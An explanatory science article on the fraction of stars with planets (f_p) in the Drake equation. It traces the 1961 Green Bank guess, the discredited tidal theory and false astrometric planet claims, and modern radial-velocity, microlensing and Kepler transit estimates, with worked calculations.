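# The Measured Fraction of Stars with Planets (f_p in the Drake Equation)

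## What f_p means and how it was guessed in 1961

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilizations in the Milky Way send out signals that people on Earth could detect. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting on extraterrestrial life at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. The equation multiplies seven factors, and the second, f_p, is the fraction of stars that have planets. In 1961 nobody had confirmed a planet around any star but the Sun, so the people at the meeting had to guess f_p from theories of how planets form and from indirect signs in the behaviour of stars. Astronomers found the first planet around another Sun-like star in 1995 and have since estimated f_p from counts of detected planets.

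### The equation and its second factor

The equation reads:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy at any one time. The table lists the seven factors as Kellermann (2024) defines them in *Frank D. Drake*, along with the values that later accounts usually report for the 1961 meeting.

| Factor | Meaning | Usual 1961 value |
|---|---|---|
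| R* | average rate at which stars form in the Galaxy | 1 per year |
| f_p | fraction of stars that have planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| n_e | average number of planets suitable for life in each system that has planets | 1 to 5 |
| f_l | fraction of suitable planets on which life arises | 1 |
| f_i | fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves | 1 |
| f_c | fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce a civilization able and willing to communicate between stars | 0.1 to 0.2 |
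| L | average time for which such a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 to 100 million years |

The first six factors together give the rate at which detectable civilizations appear, and multiplying that rate by their lifetime gives the number that exist at once. If one such civilization appears every ten years and each lasts a thousand years, there are about a hundred at any time.

To find f_p, one would count the stars that have at least one planet and divide by the number of all stars. The result cannot exceed 1. The average number of planets per star is a different quantity: all the planets divided by all the stars, including the stars that have none. It can exceed 1. If p_k stands for the share of stars with exactly k planets, then:

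f_p = 1 − p_0

planets per star = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + …

Galaxies with the same average number of planets per star can have different values of f_p. If one star in ten has ten planets and the other nine have none, the average is one planet per star, but f_p is 0.1. If every star has exactly one planet, the average is the same, but f_p is 1. f_p can never be larger than the average, because every star with planets has at least one.

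The third factor, n_e, is the average number of suitable planets per system that has planets, not per star. If f_p is 0.5 and n_e is 2, there is on average one suitable planet per star. The product f_p × n_e is therefore the closest part of the equation to the modern quantity eta-Earth, the average number of roughly Earth-sized planets that a Sun-like star has in its habitable zone (the range of distances where liquid water could last on a rocky planet's surface).

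Definitions of f_p also differ on which stars to count. Kellermann's definition covers stars in general. The plaque now at Green Bank, as transcribed in Read the Plaque's *Drake Equation*, defines R* as the formation rate of solar-type stars and f_p as the fraction "of such stars" with planetary systems. Drake (2010) recalled having in mind "good suns", meaning small and medium-sized stars that shine steadily long enough for a technological civilization to evolve. The choice matters because most stars in the Galaxy are M dwarfs, which are small, cool and red. Sun-like stars, the hydrogen-burning stars of spectral types F, G and K, are a minority, and the two groups may not have planets equally often. Any measured f_p also depends on how small a body can be and still count as a planet.

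### The value at Green Bank

The 1961 estimate of f_p is usually given as one fifth to one half, but this range is thinly documented. Drake gave no figure in his 2013 preface, *Reflections on the Equation*. He wrote that the rate of star formation was the only factor astronomers knew fairly accurately at the time, and that the others, such as the fraction of stars with planets, rested on very indirect evidence or on "informed guesses".

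Drake did recall that the group's best estimates for the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, so that N came out about equal to L. The values in the table above give a somewhat lower product, between 0.02 and 0.5. The 1961 estimates listed in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (2011) fit much worse. They include 0.5 for f_p and 2 for n_e, but only 0.01 each for f_i and f_c, so the Galaxy would have to form 10,000 stars a year to bring the product up to 1. At least some of the numbers quoted as "the 1961 values" are therefore unlikely to be the ones the meeting used. The disagreement over f_p itself is small, since 0.5 is the top of the usual range.

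### Two theories of how planets form

Opinion about how many stars have planets changed greatly before the fraction had a symbol. According to *Fraction of stars with planetary systems, fp, pre-1961* (2015), Aristotle's cosmology implied a value of zero, while the prevailing view from the late seventeenth century through the nineteenth implied a value close to 1. The implied value fell in the first half of the twentieth century because of a theory of planet formation.

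This was the tidal theory of the British scientists James Jeans and Harold Jeffreys. Jeans had concluded that a star rotating alone could not produce planets, so a second body had to be involved. A passing star would raise tides on the Sun strong enough to pull out a stream of gas, which would condense into planets. But stars are tiny compared with the distances between them, and a lasting effect required a near collision, with the passing star's centre coming within two or three stellar radii of the Sun's centre.

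Jeans worked out in the late 1920s how often that would happen. In the Sun's neighbourhood, a star should collide with another about once in 6 × 10^17 years. A close enough passage was perhaps twice as likely, but not every one would produce planets, so he settled on one planetary system per star every 5 × 10^17 years. He took the average age of the stars to be 5 × 10^12 years. Dividing that age by 5 × 10^17 years gives 10^−5, or one star in 100,000 with planets.

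Even that estimate was too high, because Jeans used a stellar age several hundred times the age that astronomers now give the universe. With an age of ten billion years, the same encounter rate yields about one star in 50 million.

In *Billions of Planetary Systems* (2002), the historian Steven Dick dates the reversal to the years between 1943 and 1958, beginning with the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell's criticism of the tidal theory. In that theory, gas torn from the Sun would have too little sideways motion to settle into orbits as wide as Jupiter's, and it would be so hot that it would disperse before it could condense.

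In 1944 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker revived a modified form of the nebular hypothesis, in which a star forms when a cloud of gas and dust contracts under its own gravity. Part of the cloud is spinning too fast to fall in, so it flattens into a disc around the young star, and planets grow in the disc. This process needs no second star and makes planets a by-product of star formation, so most stars, or at least a good share of them, should have some.

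The choice between the two theories therefore changed the estimate of f_p by a factor of tens of thousands, but the nebular hypothesis of the 1950s did not specifically predict 0.2 or 0.5.

By the end of the decade the new view had reached the general press. Time reported on a lecture by Otto Struve, director of the Green Bank observatory and host of the 1961 meeting, and put the number of planets around Sun-like stars in the Milky Way at "probably billions".

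### Slow rotation and double stars

Struve had also supplied one of the two pieces of indirect evidence. The hottest and most massive stars spin fast, often at hundreds of kilometres per second at the equator. Stars like the Sun spin slowly; the Sun's equator moves at about two kilometres per second. The argument was that Sun-like stars must have lost their spin to something, probably planets.

The physics behind this is the conservation of angular momentum, the quantity of turning motion in a body. For a ball of mass M and radius R that turns at a rate ω, it is proportional to M × R² × ω, so a cloud that shrinks to half its radius without losing angular momentum must turn four times as fast. As the cloud shrinks, the force needed to keep its outer layers moving in a circle grows as 1/R³, while gravity at the surface grows only as 1/R². Gravity eventually cannot supply that force, and the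 contraction stops well before the cloud becomes a star. Since stars exist, their clouds must have lost most of their angular momentum. As Drake described the reasoning, the forming star transferred it to companion bodies, which carry it in their orbits. The solar system fits this description, since the Sun has more than 99 per cent of the mass but the planets, mainly Jupiter, have nearly all of the angular momentum.

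Struve took the Sun's slow rotation as a sign that planets had formed. The same fact had been the standard objection to the original nebular hypothesis, because a star that formed by contraction should spin fast.

The other indirect evidence came from double stars. Many stars have a smaller star in orbit around them, and astronomers had begun to count these companions by mass. The counts suggested to some that there might be many more companions of planetary mass, too small for telescopes to show. Dick lists the Dutch-American astronomer Gerard Kuiper's 1951 work on double stars among the causes of the change in opinion. Inferring planets from these counts meant extrapolating beyond the data and assuming that planets are the small end of the same population as companion stars, which was an open question.

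### Planets that were not there

Several astronomers believed they had detected planets by astrometry, the precise measurement of positions on the sky. A star and its planet both circle their common centre of mass, so a star with an unseen planet should trace a slightly wavy path. Observers looked for the wave on photographic plates taken over years or decades.

In 1943 Kaj Strand, working at Sproul Observatory in Pennsylvania, announced a third body in the double star 61 Cygni. The same year, Dirk Reuyl and Erik Holmberg made a similar claim for another double star, 70 Ophiuchi. According to the Centauri Dreams website article *Otto Struve* (2024), Struve regarded Strand's planet as real. More precise astrometry later found no sign of it, and further observations did not confirm the companion of 70 Ophiuchi either.

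Sproul astronomers made two more claims. In 1960 Sarah Lippincott reported a planet of ten Jupiter masses around Lalande 21185, a red dwarf 8.3 light years away. In 1963 Peter van de Kamp announced a planet around Barnard's star, based on almost half a century of observations. Both used plates from the same telescope, and Centauri Dreams attributes both mistakes to systematic errors in the telescope's calibration. A small change in a telescope's optics shifts a star's image on the plate just as a planet's pull would, and a longer series of plates does not correct the error.

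It is hard to know how much these claims influenced the discussion at Green Bank. Dick treats the two from 1943 as a surprising and important part of the change in opinion, but Drake wrote that the group had clear evidence of only one planetary system, our own. The Barnard's star announcement came two years after the meeting, so it could not have influenced it.

Struve had already proposed two more promising methods in 1952. A planet as massive as Jupiter, orbiting close enough to its star to travel at about 200 kilometres per second, would shift the star's velocity back and forth by 0.2 kilometres per second, which the best spectrographs of the day could just detect. If the planet crossed in front of the star, it would also dim the star by about 2 per cent. Astronomers later found most known planets with these two methods, but neither had produced results by 1961.

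### How good was the guess?

The nebular hypothesis has held up better than the other reasons behind the 1961 figure. Its details have changed a great deal, but astronomers now see discs of gas and dust around many young stars and accept that planets form in them.

The rotation argument was wrong, because slow rotation is not a sign of planets. Sun-like stars often spin fast when young and slow down with age. They give off a wind of charged particles that their magnetic fields force to turn with the star, and this wind carries angular momentum into space. Most hot, massive stars keep their spin because they lack the outer layer of churning gas that sustains this kind of magnetic field. The double-star argument was right that companions of planetary mass are plentiful, but planets are not simply the low-mass end of the double-star population, since bodies between the largest planets and the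 smallest stars are scarce in close orbits around Sun-like stars.

National Geographic (2014) put the modern value of f_p close to one, which would make the Green Bank range of one fifth to one half too low by a factor of between two and five. That is a small error for an equation in which other factors are uncertain by many powers of ten, but it is only weak evidence that the participants guessed well. Because f_p cannot exceed 1, any guess of 0.2 or more can be too low by a factor of five at most. A guess that high could be badly wrong only if planets were rare. The participants chose the right theory, and their numerical estimate added little to it.

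The evidence available in 1961 would have been the same if planets had been rare. Sun-like stars would have spun just as slowly, and the Sproul plates would have contained the same errors. Apart from the solar system itself, none of the evidence considered at Green Bank demonstrably depended on how common planets are, so that evidence could not measure f_p. *Fraction of stars with planetary systems, fp, 1961 to the present* (2015) describes the state of knowledge in 1961 as "ignorance" and the next three decades as a period of speculation. Lippincott was right that Lalande 21185 has planets, but the plates had not shown them. Astronomers now know of two, with about 3 and 14 times the mass of the Earth.

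## Radial-velocity and microlensing surveys

Astronomers first measured f_p with two methods that detect planets through gravity. In radial-velocity surveys, they look for the back-and-forth motion that a planet gives its star. In microlensing surveys, they look for the brightening of a distant star when a nearer star and its planets bend its light. Radial velocity works best for heavy planets close to their stars, and microlensing for cold planets roughly 1 to 10 AU from their stars (1 AU is the average Earth-Sun distance). Both methods miss most of the planets that exist, so any rate depends heavily on an estimate of how many were missed.

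### The radial-velocity method

As a star circles the centre of mass that it shares with a planet, it moves towards the Earth for part of each orbit and away from it for the rest. Its light shifts to slightly shorter wavelengths as it approaches and to slightly longer ones as it recedes. Astronomers spread the light into a spectrum and measure the positions of its dark lines night after night. If the star's velocity rises and falls regularly, the period of the change is the planet's orbital period, and the size of the change depends on the planet's mass. For a circular orbit:

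K ≈ 28.4 m/s × (m sin i / M_Jupiter) × (M_star / M_Sun)^(−2/3) × (P / 1 year)^(−1/3)

K is the star's greatest velocity along the line of sight, m is the planet's mass and P is its period. The angle i is the tilt of the orbit, which is 90 degrees when the orbit is edge-on to the Earth. Astronomers usually do not know the tilt, so they obtain only m sin i, the smallest mass the planet could have. For randomly tilted orbits, this minimum averages about 80 per cent of the true mass.

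Jupiter moves the Sun at 12.5 metres per second over 12 years, and the Earth moves it at 9 centimetres per second. Heavy planets with short periods are therefore the easiest to find. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz of the Geneva Observatory announced one around 51 Pegasi, a star much like the Sun. The planet, 51 Pegasi b, has at least half of Jupiter's mass and circles its star every 4.2 days, moving the star at about 56 metres per second. In 1952 Struve had suggested looking for a planet much like it.

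Planets like 51 Pegasi b are easy to find but rare, so a list of early discoveries would have given a very misleading picture of the planet population. Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Intrinsic Multiplicity Distribution of Exoplanets Revealed from the Radial Velocity Method*, estimate that there are about 0.7 giant planets within 0.1 AU for every 100 Sun-like stars.

### From detections to a rate

To correct for missed planets, astronomers estimate a survey's completeness, the share of real planets of a given kind that it would have detected. They can add the signals of imaginary planets to the real measurements and count how many their search recovers. The average number of planets per star is then:

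planets per star = planets detected / (stars observed × completeness)

Li and Zhu analyzed a sample of 822 Sun-like stars with 70 detected giant planets, defined as planets of at least 0.3 Jupiter masses within 10 AU. The average completeness for such planets was 0.61, so the rate is 70 / (822 × 0.61), or 0.14 giant planets per star.

Completeness is much lower for small planets and long periods, so astronomers usually correct for each kind of planet separately. If a survey would have detected a certain kind of planet around only one in ten of its stars, each detection counts as ten planets. The result is therefore sensitive to a few detections near the instrument's detection limit. Astronomers cannot make this correction for planets that the survey could not have detected around any of its stars.

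Calculating f_p requires a further step, because a star with three planets offers three chances of a detection. Astronomers commonly keep only the planet with the strongest signal in each system and correct for how detectable it is, but this can overstate the fraction when systems have several planets. Li and Zhu instead modelled how many planets each system has, and found that 10.6 ± 1.2 per cent of the stars have at least one giant planet within 10 AU. A similar analysis of a Californian survey gave a higher figure, 15.8 ± 2.1 per cent, possibly because its stars contain different amounts of heavy elements.

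### HARPS and CARMENES

In *The HARPS search for southern extra-solar planets XXXIV*, Mayor and colleagues (2011) combined eight years of observations from HARPS, a spectrograph at La Silla in Chile, with data from an older instrument, CORALIE. They counted 155 planets in 102 systems among 822 stars, so 12 per cent of the stars had a detected planet. After correcting for planets the observations would have missed, they concluded that more than half of Sun-like stars have at least one planet with a period under 100 days, and that 65 to 75 per cent have at least one with a period under ten years.

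These figures already exceed the Green Bank range of 0.2 to 0.5, but they depend on a correction that multiplies the observed fraction by five or six. They also exclude planets whose orbits take longer than the period limit, so a star whose only planet had Saturn's 29-year orbit would count as having none.

M dwarfs suit the method because a planet moves a light star more than a heavy one. A planet of five Earth masses on a ten-day orbit would move the Sun at 1.5 metres per second and a star of 0.3 solar masses at 3.3 metres per second. The CARMENES team observed 362 M dwarfs from Calar Alto in Spain between 2016 and 2020. Ribas and colleagues (2023) used 238 of them to calculate planet rates in *The CARMENES search for exoplanets around M dwarfs*. They left out stars with close stellar companions, strongly varying velocities or fewer than ten measurements, and stars added later because a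 transit survey had already found a possible planet.

The survey detected 53 planets in 43 systems among the 238 stars. Its overall sensitivity was only 15 per cent for planets with minimum masses of 1 to 1,000 Earth masses and periods of 1 to 1,000 days. After correcting for this, the team obtained 1.44 ± 0.20 planets per star. They repeated the analysis with one planet per system and estimated that 94 per cent of the stars have a planet (error range 85 to 98 per cent).

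The 94 per cent is a direct estimate of f_p for quiet M dwarfs without close stellar companions, but much of it depends on how the team assumed small planets are distributed by mass where the survey was least sensitive. They used a power law in which smaller planets are more common, and obtained 1.06 ± 0.17 planets per star for planets of 1 to 10 Earth masses with periods up to 100 days. When they assumed equal numbers of planets in equal logarithmic intervals of mass, the same data gave 0.58. No reasonable assumption makes planets rare around M dwarfs, but the conclusion that nearly every M dwarf has one is less secure than the small error range suggests.

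A star's own activity can also imitate a planet. As the star rotates, dark spots cross its face and distort its spectral lines at regular intervals. Ribas and colleagues found no sign of a planet with a 74-day period that other astronomers had reported around the star GJ 96, and they attributed a 28-day signal to activity. A 2017 study gave the wrong period for one of the planets of Lalande 21185, the star around which Lippincott had mistakenly reported a planet in 1960. Later measurements corrected the period from 9.9 days to 12.9.

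### The microlensing method

Mass bends light, so a star can act as a lens. When one star passes almost exactly in front of another, its gravity splits the distant star's light into two images. They are too close together for an ordinary telescope to separate, but their combined light is brighter than the distant star would be without the lens, so the distant star appears to brighten and fade, typically over weeks or months. If the nearer star has a planet close to one of the images, the planet distorts that image and briefly changes the brightness again. The extra signal lasts a few hours for a planet of Earth's mass and a few days for one of Jupiter's.

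With perfect alignment, the image would be a ring. Its angular radius, the Einstein radius, sets the scale on which the method can find planets:

θ_E = √[(4GM/c²) × (1/D_L − 1/D_S)]

M is the mass of the lens star, and D_L and D_S are the distances to the lens and to the distant source star. For a lens of 0.3 solar masses about halfway to the centre of the Galaxy, the radius corresponds to roughly 2 AU at the lens. Planets near the ring are most likely to disturb an image, so the method is most sensitive between about 1 and 5 AU (Mróz and Poleski 2023, *Exoplanet Occurrence Rates from Microlensing Surveys*). These orbits are cold, near or beyond the distance at which ice could form in the disc around the young star.

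The shape of the light curve gives the ratio of the planet's mass to the star's and their separation on the sky in Einstein radii, but often does not give either mass directly. The alignment does not repeat, so astronomers cannot check the signal later. But they do not need to see light from the planet's star, so their samples include faint M dwarfs.

Fewer than one star in a million is undergoing microlensing at any moment, so survey teams monitor hundreds of millions of stars towards the Galactic centre. To find the survey's completeness, they simulate planets with different mass ratios, separations and positions for each event, and calculate which would have left a detectable signal. Adding the detection probabilities over all events gives the number of planets of a given kind the survey would have found if every lens star had exactly one.

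### Cassan's 1.6 planets per star

The best-known microlensing estimate comes from Cassan, Kubas and colleagues (2012), in *One or more bound planets per Milky Way star from microlensing observations*. Their team, PLANET, closely followed events that the OGLE survey had found between 2002 and 2007. Mróz and Poleski put the number of events at 440, but a later microlensing paper gives 199. The team calculated detection probabilities from the 2004 season, in which 43 of 98 events met its quality standard, and scaled the results to the other years.

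Only three planets fitted the observing strategy closely enough to use. One had 3.8 times Jupiter's mass, one had about 0.2 Jupiter masses and one had 5.5 Earth masses. The team combined them with two earlier results: an estimate of how the number of planets changes with mass, and an estimate of how common they are overall. That brought the number of detections behind the result to ten, by the team's own count. The combined rate was:

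f = 10^(−0.62) × (M / M_Saturn)^(−0.73)

Here f is the number of planets per star for each factor of ten in orbital distance and each factor of ten in planet mass. The negative exponent means light planets are more common than heavy ones. Integrating f over the base-10 logarithms of distance and mass across the survey's range (0.5 to 10 AU and 5 Earth masses to 10 Jupiter masses) gives the total number of planets per star in that range.

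The rate does not depend on distance, so the distance part is just the width of the range:

log 10 − log 0.5 = 1.30

For the mass part, let x be the planet's mass divided by Saturn's, which is 95.2 Earth masses. The lower limit is x = 0.0525 and the upper limit is x = 33.4:

∫ x^(−0.73) d log x = (0.0525^(−0.73) − 33.4^(−0.73)) / (0.73 × ln 10) = (8.59 − 0.08) / 1.68 = 5.07

Since 10^(−0.62) is 0.240, the total is:

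0.240 × 1.30 × 5.07 = 1.58, or about 1.6 planets per star

Splitting the integral by mass shows where those planets come from.

| Planet mass | Planets per star | PLANET's own detections |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 Earth masses | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10–30 Earth masses | 0.53 | 0 |
| 30–95 Earth masses | 0.25 | 1 |
| 95 Earth masses to 10 Jupiter masses | 0.17 | 1 |

Almost three quarters of the total lies below 30 Earth masses, where PLANET detected one planet. The result for small planets therefore depends largely on assuming that one power law holds over the whole mass range.

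Cassan and colleagues estimated a total of 1.6 planets per star, with a 68 per cent range of about 0.7 to 2.3. This range includes values below one, so the data did not establish the "one or more" in the paper's title.

Even an exact average of 1.6 planets per star would not determine f_p, which also depends on how the planets are distributed. If they were scattered among stars at random, the share of stars with none would be e^(−1.6), or 20 per cent, and f_p would be 0.8. Averages of 0.7 and 2.3 would then give f_p values of about 0.5 and 0.9. But planets may cluster, because a disc that forms one may easily form others. If every star with planets had four in this range, an average of 1.6 would mean that 60 per cent of stars had none. If planets were spread more evenly than at random, fewer than 20 per cent of stars would have none.

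### Later microlensing surveys

In *The Exoplanet Mass-Ratio Function from the MOA-II Survey*, Suzuki, Bennett and colleagues (2016) tested the power law on a much larger sample of 1,474 events from 2007 to 2012 and found planetary signals in 23. Their telescope in New Zealand observed wide areas of sky at regular intervals, so they did not have to rely on events that a follow-up team had chosen as promising.

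When they combined their results with the earlier samples, for a total of 30 planets, a single power law fitted poorly. The number of planets rose towards lower mass ratios until about 1.7 × 10^(−4), then appeared to level off or fall. For a typical lens star, that ratio corresponds to around 20 to 30 Earth masses. The change matters because most of Cassan's total came from the steady rise towards small planets. Integrating the new function over approximately the same range gives about 0.8 planets per star, assuming a lens of 0.6 solar masses and an Einstein radius of 2.5 AU. That is half of Cassan's figure, though within its error range.

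The break itself did not survive the next large sample. Zang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Microlensing events indicate that super-Earth exoplanets are common in Jupiter-like orbits*, used 63 planets from 60 events observed by the Korea Microlensing Telescope Network. The network has telescopes in Chile, Australia and South Africa, so one of them can often observe when it is daytime or cloudy at the others. This helps with super-Earths, whose signals may last only a few hours. (ESO, the European Southern Observatory, uses the name for planets of one to ten Earth masses.)

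The smallest planet in the sample has a mass ratio about twice that of the Earth to the Sun. It probably has close to the Earth's mass and orbits at about 10 AU, a little farther out than Saturn. Zang and colleagues estimated 0.35 super-Earths per star for each factor of ten in separation, with an error range of 0.21 to 0.69. They found no break where Suzuki's team had placed it. Two groups of planets fitted their data best, one centred on super-Earths and the other on gas giants, with relatively few planets between them.

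Small cold planets are thus common, but the estimated total is still lower than Cassan's. Counting all planets in their range, Zang's team found 0.65 per star for each factor of ten in separation. If that rate held from 0.5 to 10 AU, there would be about 0.85 planets per star, including planets down to roughly Earth's mass. Counting only planets above Cassan's limit of five Earth masses would lower the figure to around 0.4, based on the team's simpler power-law fit and a star of 0.6 solar masses. An average of one or more cold planets per star is possible, but the best estimate from current evidence is lower.

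This does not bring the overall number of planets below one per star, because microlensing misses most planets on close orbits. The CARMENES count includes orbits of up to 1,000 days, or about 1.3 AU from a star of 0.3 solar masses, so the two counts cover mostly different planets. Adding them would give a rough total of planets per star, with some double counting where their ranges overlap, but it would not give f_p, since many stars could have both close and distant planets.

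### Free-floating planets and the Roman telescope

Microlensing can also detect planets with no visible star, because a planet alone in space can act as a lens and produce a very short event. Such free-floating planets may have formed around stars and then been thrown out by the gravity of other planets. Mróz and Poleski conclude that free-floating planets seem to be more common than planets bound to stars.

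Free-floating planets do not count towards f_p, however numerous they are, because f_p is a fraction of stars. A star that has lost planets counts only if it still has at least one. It can be hard to tell whether a particular planet is free-floating, because a planet on a very wide orbit may produce the same short microlensing event as a planet with no star. If an apparently free-floating planet turns out to orbit a star, that star counts towards f_p.

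NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope should improve the figures for both groups. It lifted off on 30 August 2026, according to IPAC's *Ready to Roman* (2026). NASA released the telescope's first images on 7 December, and CBS News' *NASA unveils stunning "first light" images from the Roman Space Telescope* (2026) described it as working almost flawlessly at the start of its search for planets. Its microlensing survey has not yet produced a planet count.

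Roman can watch crowded fields near the Galactic centre from space, without interruptions from daylight or weather. Astronomers expect it to find smaller planets than ground-based surveys can, over a wider range of orbits. Its sharp images should also help them identify the lens stars and so turn mass ratios into actual masses. In 2019 Matthew Penny and colleagues predicted that the survey would find about 1,400 planets bound to stars, more than twenty times the number in Zang's sample. They based this on Cassan's rate, so Roman may find fewer if the lower rates from later surveys are right.

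## Kepler's transit survey and the count of Earth-like planets

NASA's Kepler space telescope supplied the most data on how common planets are. From 2009 to 2013 it monitored more than 150,000 stars, most of them Sun-like, for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet crosses in front of its star. Two 2026 analyses both found an average of about 2.5 planets per star, counting planets with at least half the Earth's radius and orbital periods of up to 300 days. Published values of f_p agree much less closely, ranging from 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, partly because they are based on different sets of planets. Estimates of eta-Earth differ by more than a factor of ten because planets like the Earth were at the limit of what Kepler could detect.

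### The transit method

A planet that passes between its star and the Earth blocks a share of the starlight equal to the ratio of the areas of the two discs:

depth of the dip = (R_planet / R_star)²

Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1 per cent, and the Earth would dim it by 0.0084 per cent. The dip recurs once per orbit, so the interval between dips is the planet's period. The depth gives the planet's radius if astronomers know the star's radius.

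Most planets never transit, because their orbits are not close enough to edge-on as seen from the Earth. For a circular orbit of radius a with a random tilt:

chance of a transit ≈ R_star / a

A planet 0.05 AU from a star like the Sun has a 9 per cent chance of transiting. At 1 AU the chance is 0.47 per cent, or 1 in 215. Each transiting planet at 1 AU therefore stands for about 215 planets, most of which do not transit. Astronomers must also correct for transits that the search missed and for reported planets that are not real:

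planets per star = (1 / stars observed) × sum of [reliability × (a / R_star) / detection chance]

The sum runs over all reported planets. Reliability is the probability that a reported planet is real, and the detection chance is the probability that the search would find such a planet if it transits. If the search finds one in ten transiting planets of a certain kind at 1 AU, a detection that is certainly real counts as 2,150 planets, which adds 0.014 planets per star in a survey of 150,000 stars. A detection with an even chance of being real adds 0.007.

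### Kepler's design and its false alarms

Kepler's designers wanted to find a few tens of Earth-like planets if every Sun-like star had one. The odds that such a planet's orbit is aligned so that it transits its star are only 1 in 215, so they needed to observe a very large number of stars almost continuously for several years. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes why the telescope fell short of this goal.

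About two thirds of the Sun-like stars that Kepler observed turned out to vary in brightness more than the Sun does, so the telescope had to record more transits than planned to detect a small planet. NASA approved a four-year extension, but in 2013 a second of the four reaction wheels that kept the telescope steady failed, and Kepler could no longer point precisely at its original field. It had observed those stars over a span of 1,420 days. The team required three transits for a detection, and three transits span two orbits, so the longest orbital period that Kepler could detect was 710 days.

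The instrument also produced false signals. Its electronics were sensitive to temperature, which changed as the telescope circled the Sun every 372.5 days. This caused many false dips about as deep as the Earth's transit and recurring about once a year, as the transits of a planet like the Earth would. Cosmic-ray hits on the detector added more false signals with periods of 200 to 700 days.

To measure reliability, the team ran its search on data altered to contain no detectable planets. In one version they turned the brightness records upside down, so that real dips became bumps. In another they shuffled the observing seasons, so that real transits no longer recurred at regular intervals. Any planet the search still reported had to be a false alarm. They measured the chance of detecting a real planet with the usual test using artificial signals, but only for periods below 500 days.

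### From planets per star to f_p

To estimate the average number of planets per star, astronomers can treat each planet separately, because its chance of transiting depends only on its distance from its star and the star's size. To estimate f_p, they need the chance that at least one of a star's planets transits, which depends on how many planets the star has and how their orbits are tilted relative to each other. Transits alone do not determine either.

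Suppose, for simplicity, that every planet has a 3 per cent chance of transiting. If every star has one planet, 3 per cent of stars show a transit. If one star in three has three planets whose orbits are tilted independently, 2.9 per cent of stars show a transit, and nearly all of those stars show only one planet. The average is one planet per star in both cases and the data look almost the same, but f_p is 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

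Studies published between 2013 and 2015 concluded that more than half of Sun-like stars have planets of the kind Kepler detected. They used the probability that the innermost or most easily detected planet transits as the probability that any planet in the system does. Zhu, Petrovich and colleagues (2018), in *About 30% of Sun-like Stars Have Kepler-like Planetary Systems*, pointed out that this is correct only if all of a star's planets orbit in the same plane. If the orbits are tilted relative to one another, at least one planet is more likely to transit, so fewer systems can account for the same detections. They argued that the same kind of shortcut had inflated the fractions from radial-velocity surveys such as HARPS.

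Astronomers have used the timing of transits to find planets that do not transit. A planet alone with its star transits at regular intervals, but the gravity of a second planet can make some transits come early or late. In a catalogue of 260 Kepler planets with such variations, 121 were the only transiting planet of their star. Many stars that seem to have one planet must therefore have others.

Zhu's team applied this to 30,759 Sun-like stars, around which Kepler had found 827 planets in 589 systems. They looked for the combination of planet numbers and orbital tilts that best reproduced both the transits and the timing variations. They concluded that 30 ± 3 per cent of Sun-like stars have at least one planet of roughly the Earth's size or larger with a period under 400 days. There were about 0.9 such planets per star, so each planetary system has about three on average. Systems with fewer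 planets had more widely tilted orbits, which is why the earlier shortcut failed.

### Models that include smaller planets

Two studies from 2026 count planets down to half Earth's radius, slightly smaller than Mars. Both simulate planetary systems, calculate which planets Kepler would have detected, and adjust the systems until the simulated detections resemble the real ones.

*ExoMOD I* (Nesvorný, Yahalomi and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 2.4 ± 0.2 planets per star, for planets of 0.5 to 7 Earth radii with periods of 3 to 300 days. In its simulations, about 2.3 per cent of the planets transit and only 1 per cent transit and are detectable, so the average depends on correcting the number of detected planets upward by a factor of about 100.

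In their best-fitting models, 97 per cent of stars have at least one such planet. But these models assume that planets are scattered among stars at random, so the number per star follows a Poisson distribution. With the fitted mean of 3 to 3.5 planets, including some beyond the 300-day limit, that assumption alone leaves only 3 to 5 per cent of stars without any. In another set of models, every star has at least one planet by construction. Kepler cannot distinguish a star without planets from one whose planets do not transit, and Nesvorný and colleagues warn that the inferred share of stars without planets depends strongly on the model.

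*Architectures of Exoplanetary Systems. IV* (He and Ford, 2026) reports almost the same average, 2.5 planets per star. It also gives the fraction of stars that have each of several kinds of planet. The values below come from the version of the model that best matched the Kepler data, in which planets around the same star tend to start with similar masses.

| Planet radius (Earth = 1) | Period (days) | Planets per star | Fraction of stars with at least one |
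|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–10 | 3–300 | 2.49 | 0.87 (set in advance) |
| 0.75–2.5 | 50–300 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 1.4–2.8 | 3–100 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.75–1.4 | 3–100 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2–4 | 3–100 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The 0.87 in the first row comes from an assumed value, not a new measurement. To reduce the number of quantities they had to fit, He and Ford fixed the share of stars with planetary systems at 0.88 for a star of typical colour, a value from their own 2020 model. The other fractions in the table are model results, but they also depend on this choice because the model spreads its planets over 88 per cent of stars.

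Different size limits explain part of the gap between these fractions and Zhu's 30 per cent. A star whose only close planet is the size of Mars counts as having a planet in the 2026 models but not in Zhu's analysis. The different period limits narrow the gap, because Zhu's team included planets with orbital periods up to 400 days rather than 300.

However, the limits on planet size and period cannot explain the whole difference between the estimates. Zhu's range includes all planets of 1.4 to 2.8 Earth radii with periods of 3 to 100 days, which He and Ford find around 37 ± 2 per cent of stars. That is already more than Zhu's figure for the whole range. The rest of the difference must come from the data used and from assumptions about how planets are grouped. The evidence supports an f_p of at least about 0.3 for Sun-like stars, and probably much more if small planets are included, but neither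 0.87 nor 0.97 is a measured value.

### Eta-Earth as f_p times n_e

This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because the Drake equation uses f_p only in a product with n_e, in which the number of stars with planets cancels out:

f_p × n_e = (stars with planets / all stars) × (suitable planets / stars with planets) = suitable planets / all stars

If there are 0.2 suitable planets per star, n_e is 0.67 when f_p is 0.3 and 0.22 when f_p is 0.9. The product of f_p and n_e is 0.2 either way, so astronomers can estimate it without knowing f_p, as they do with eta-Earth.

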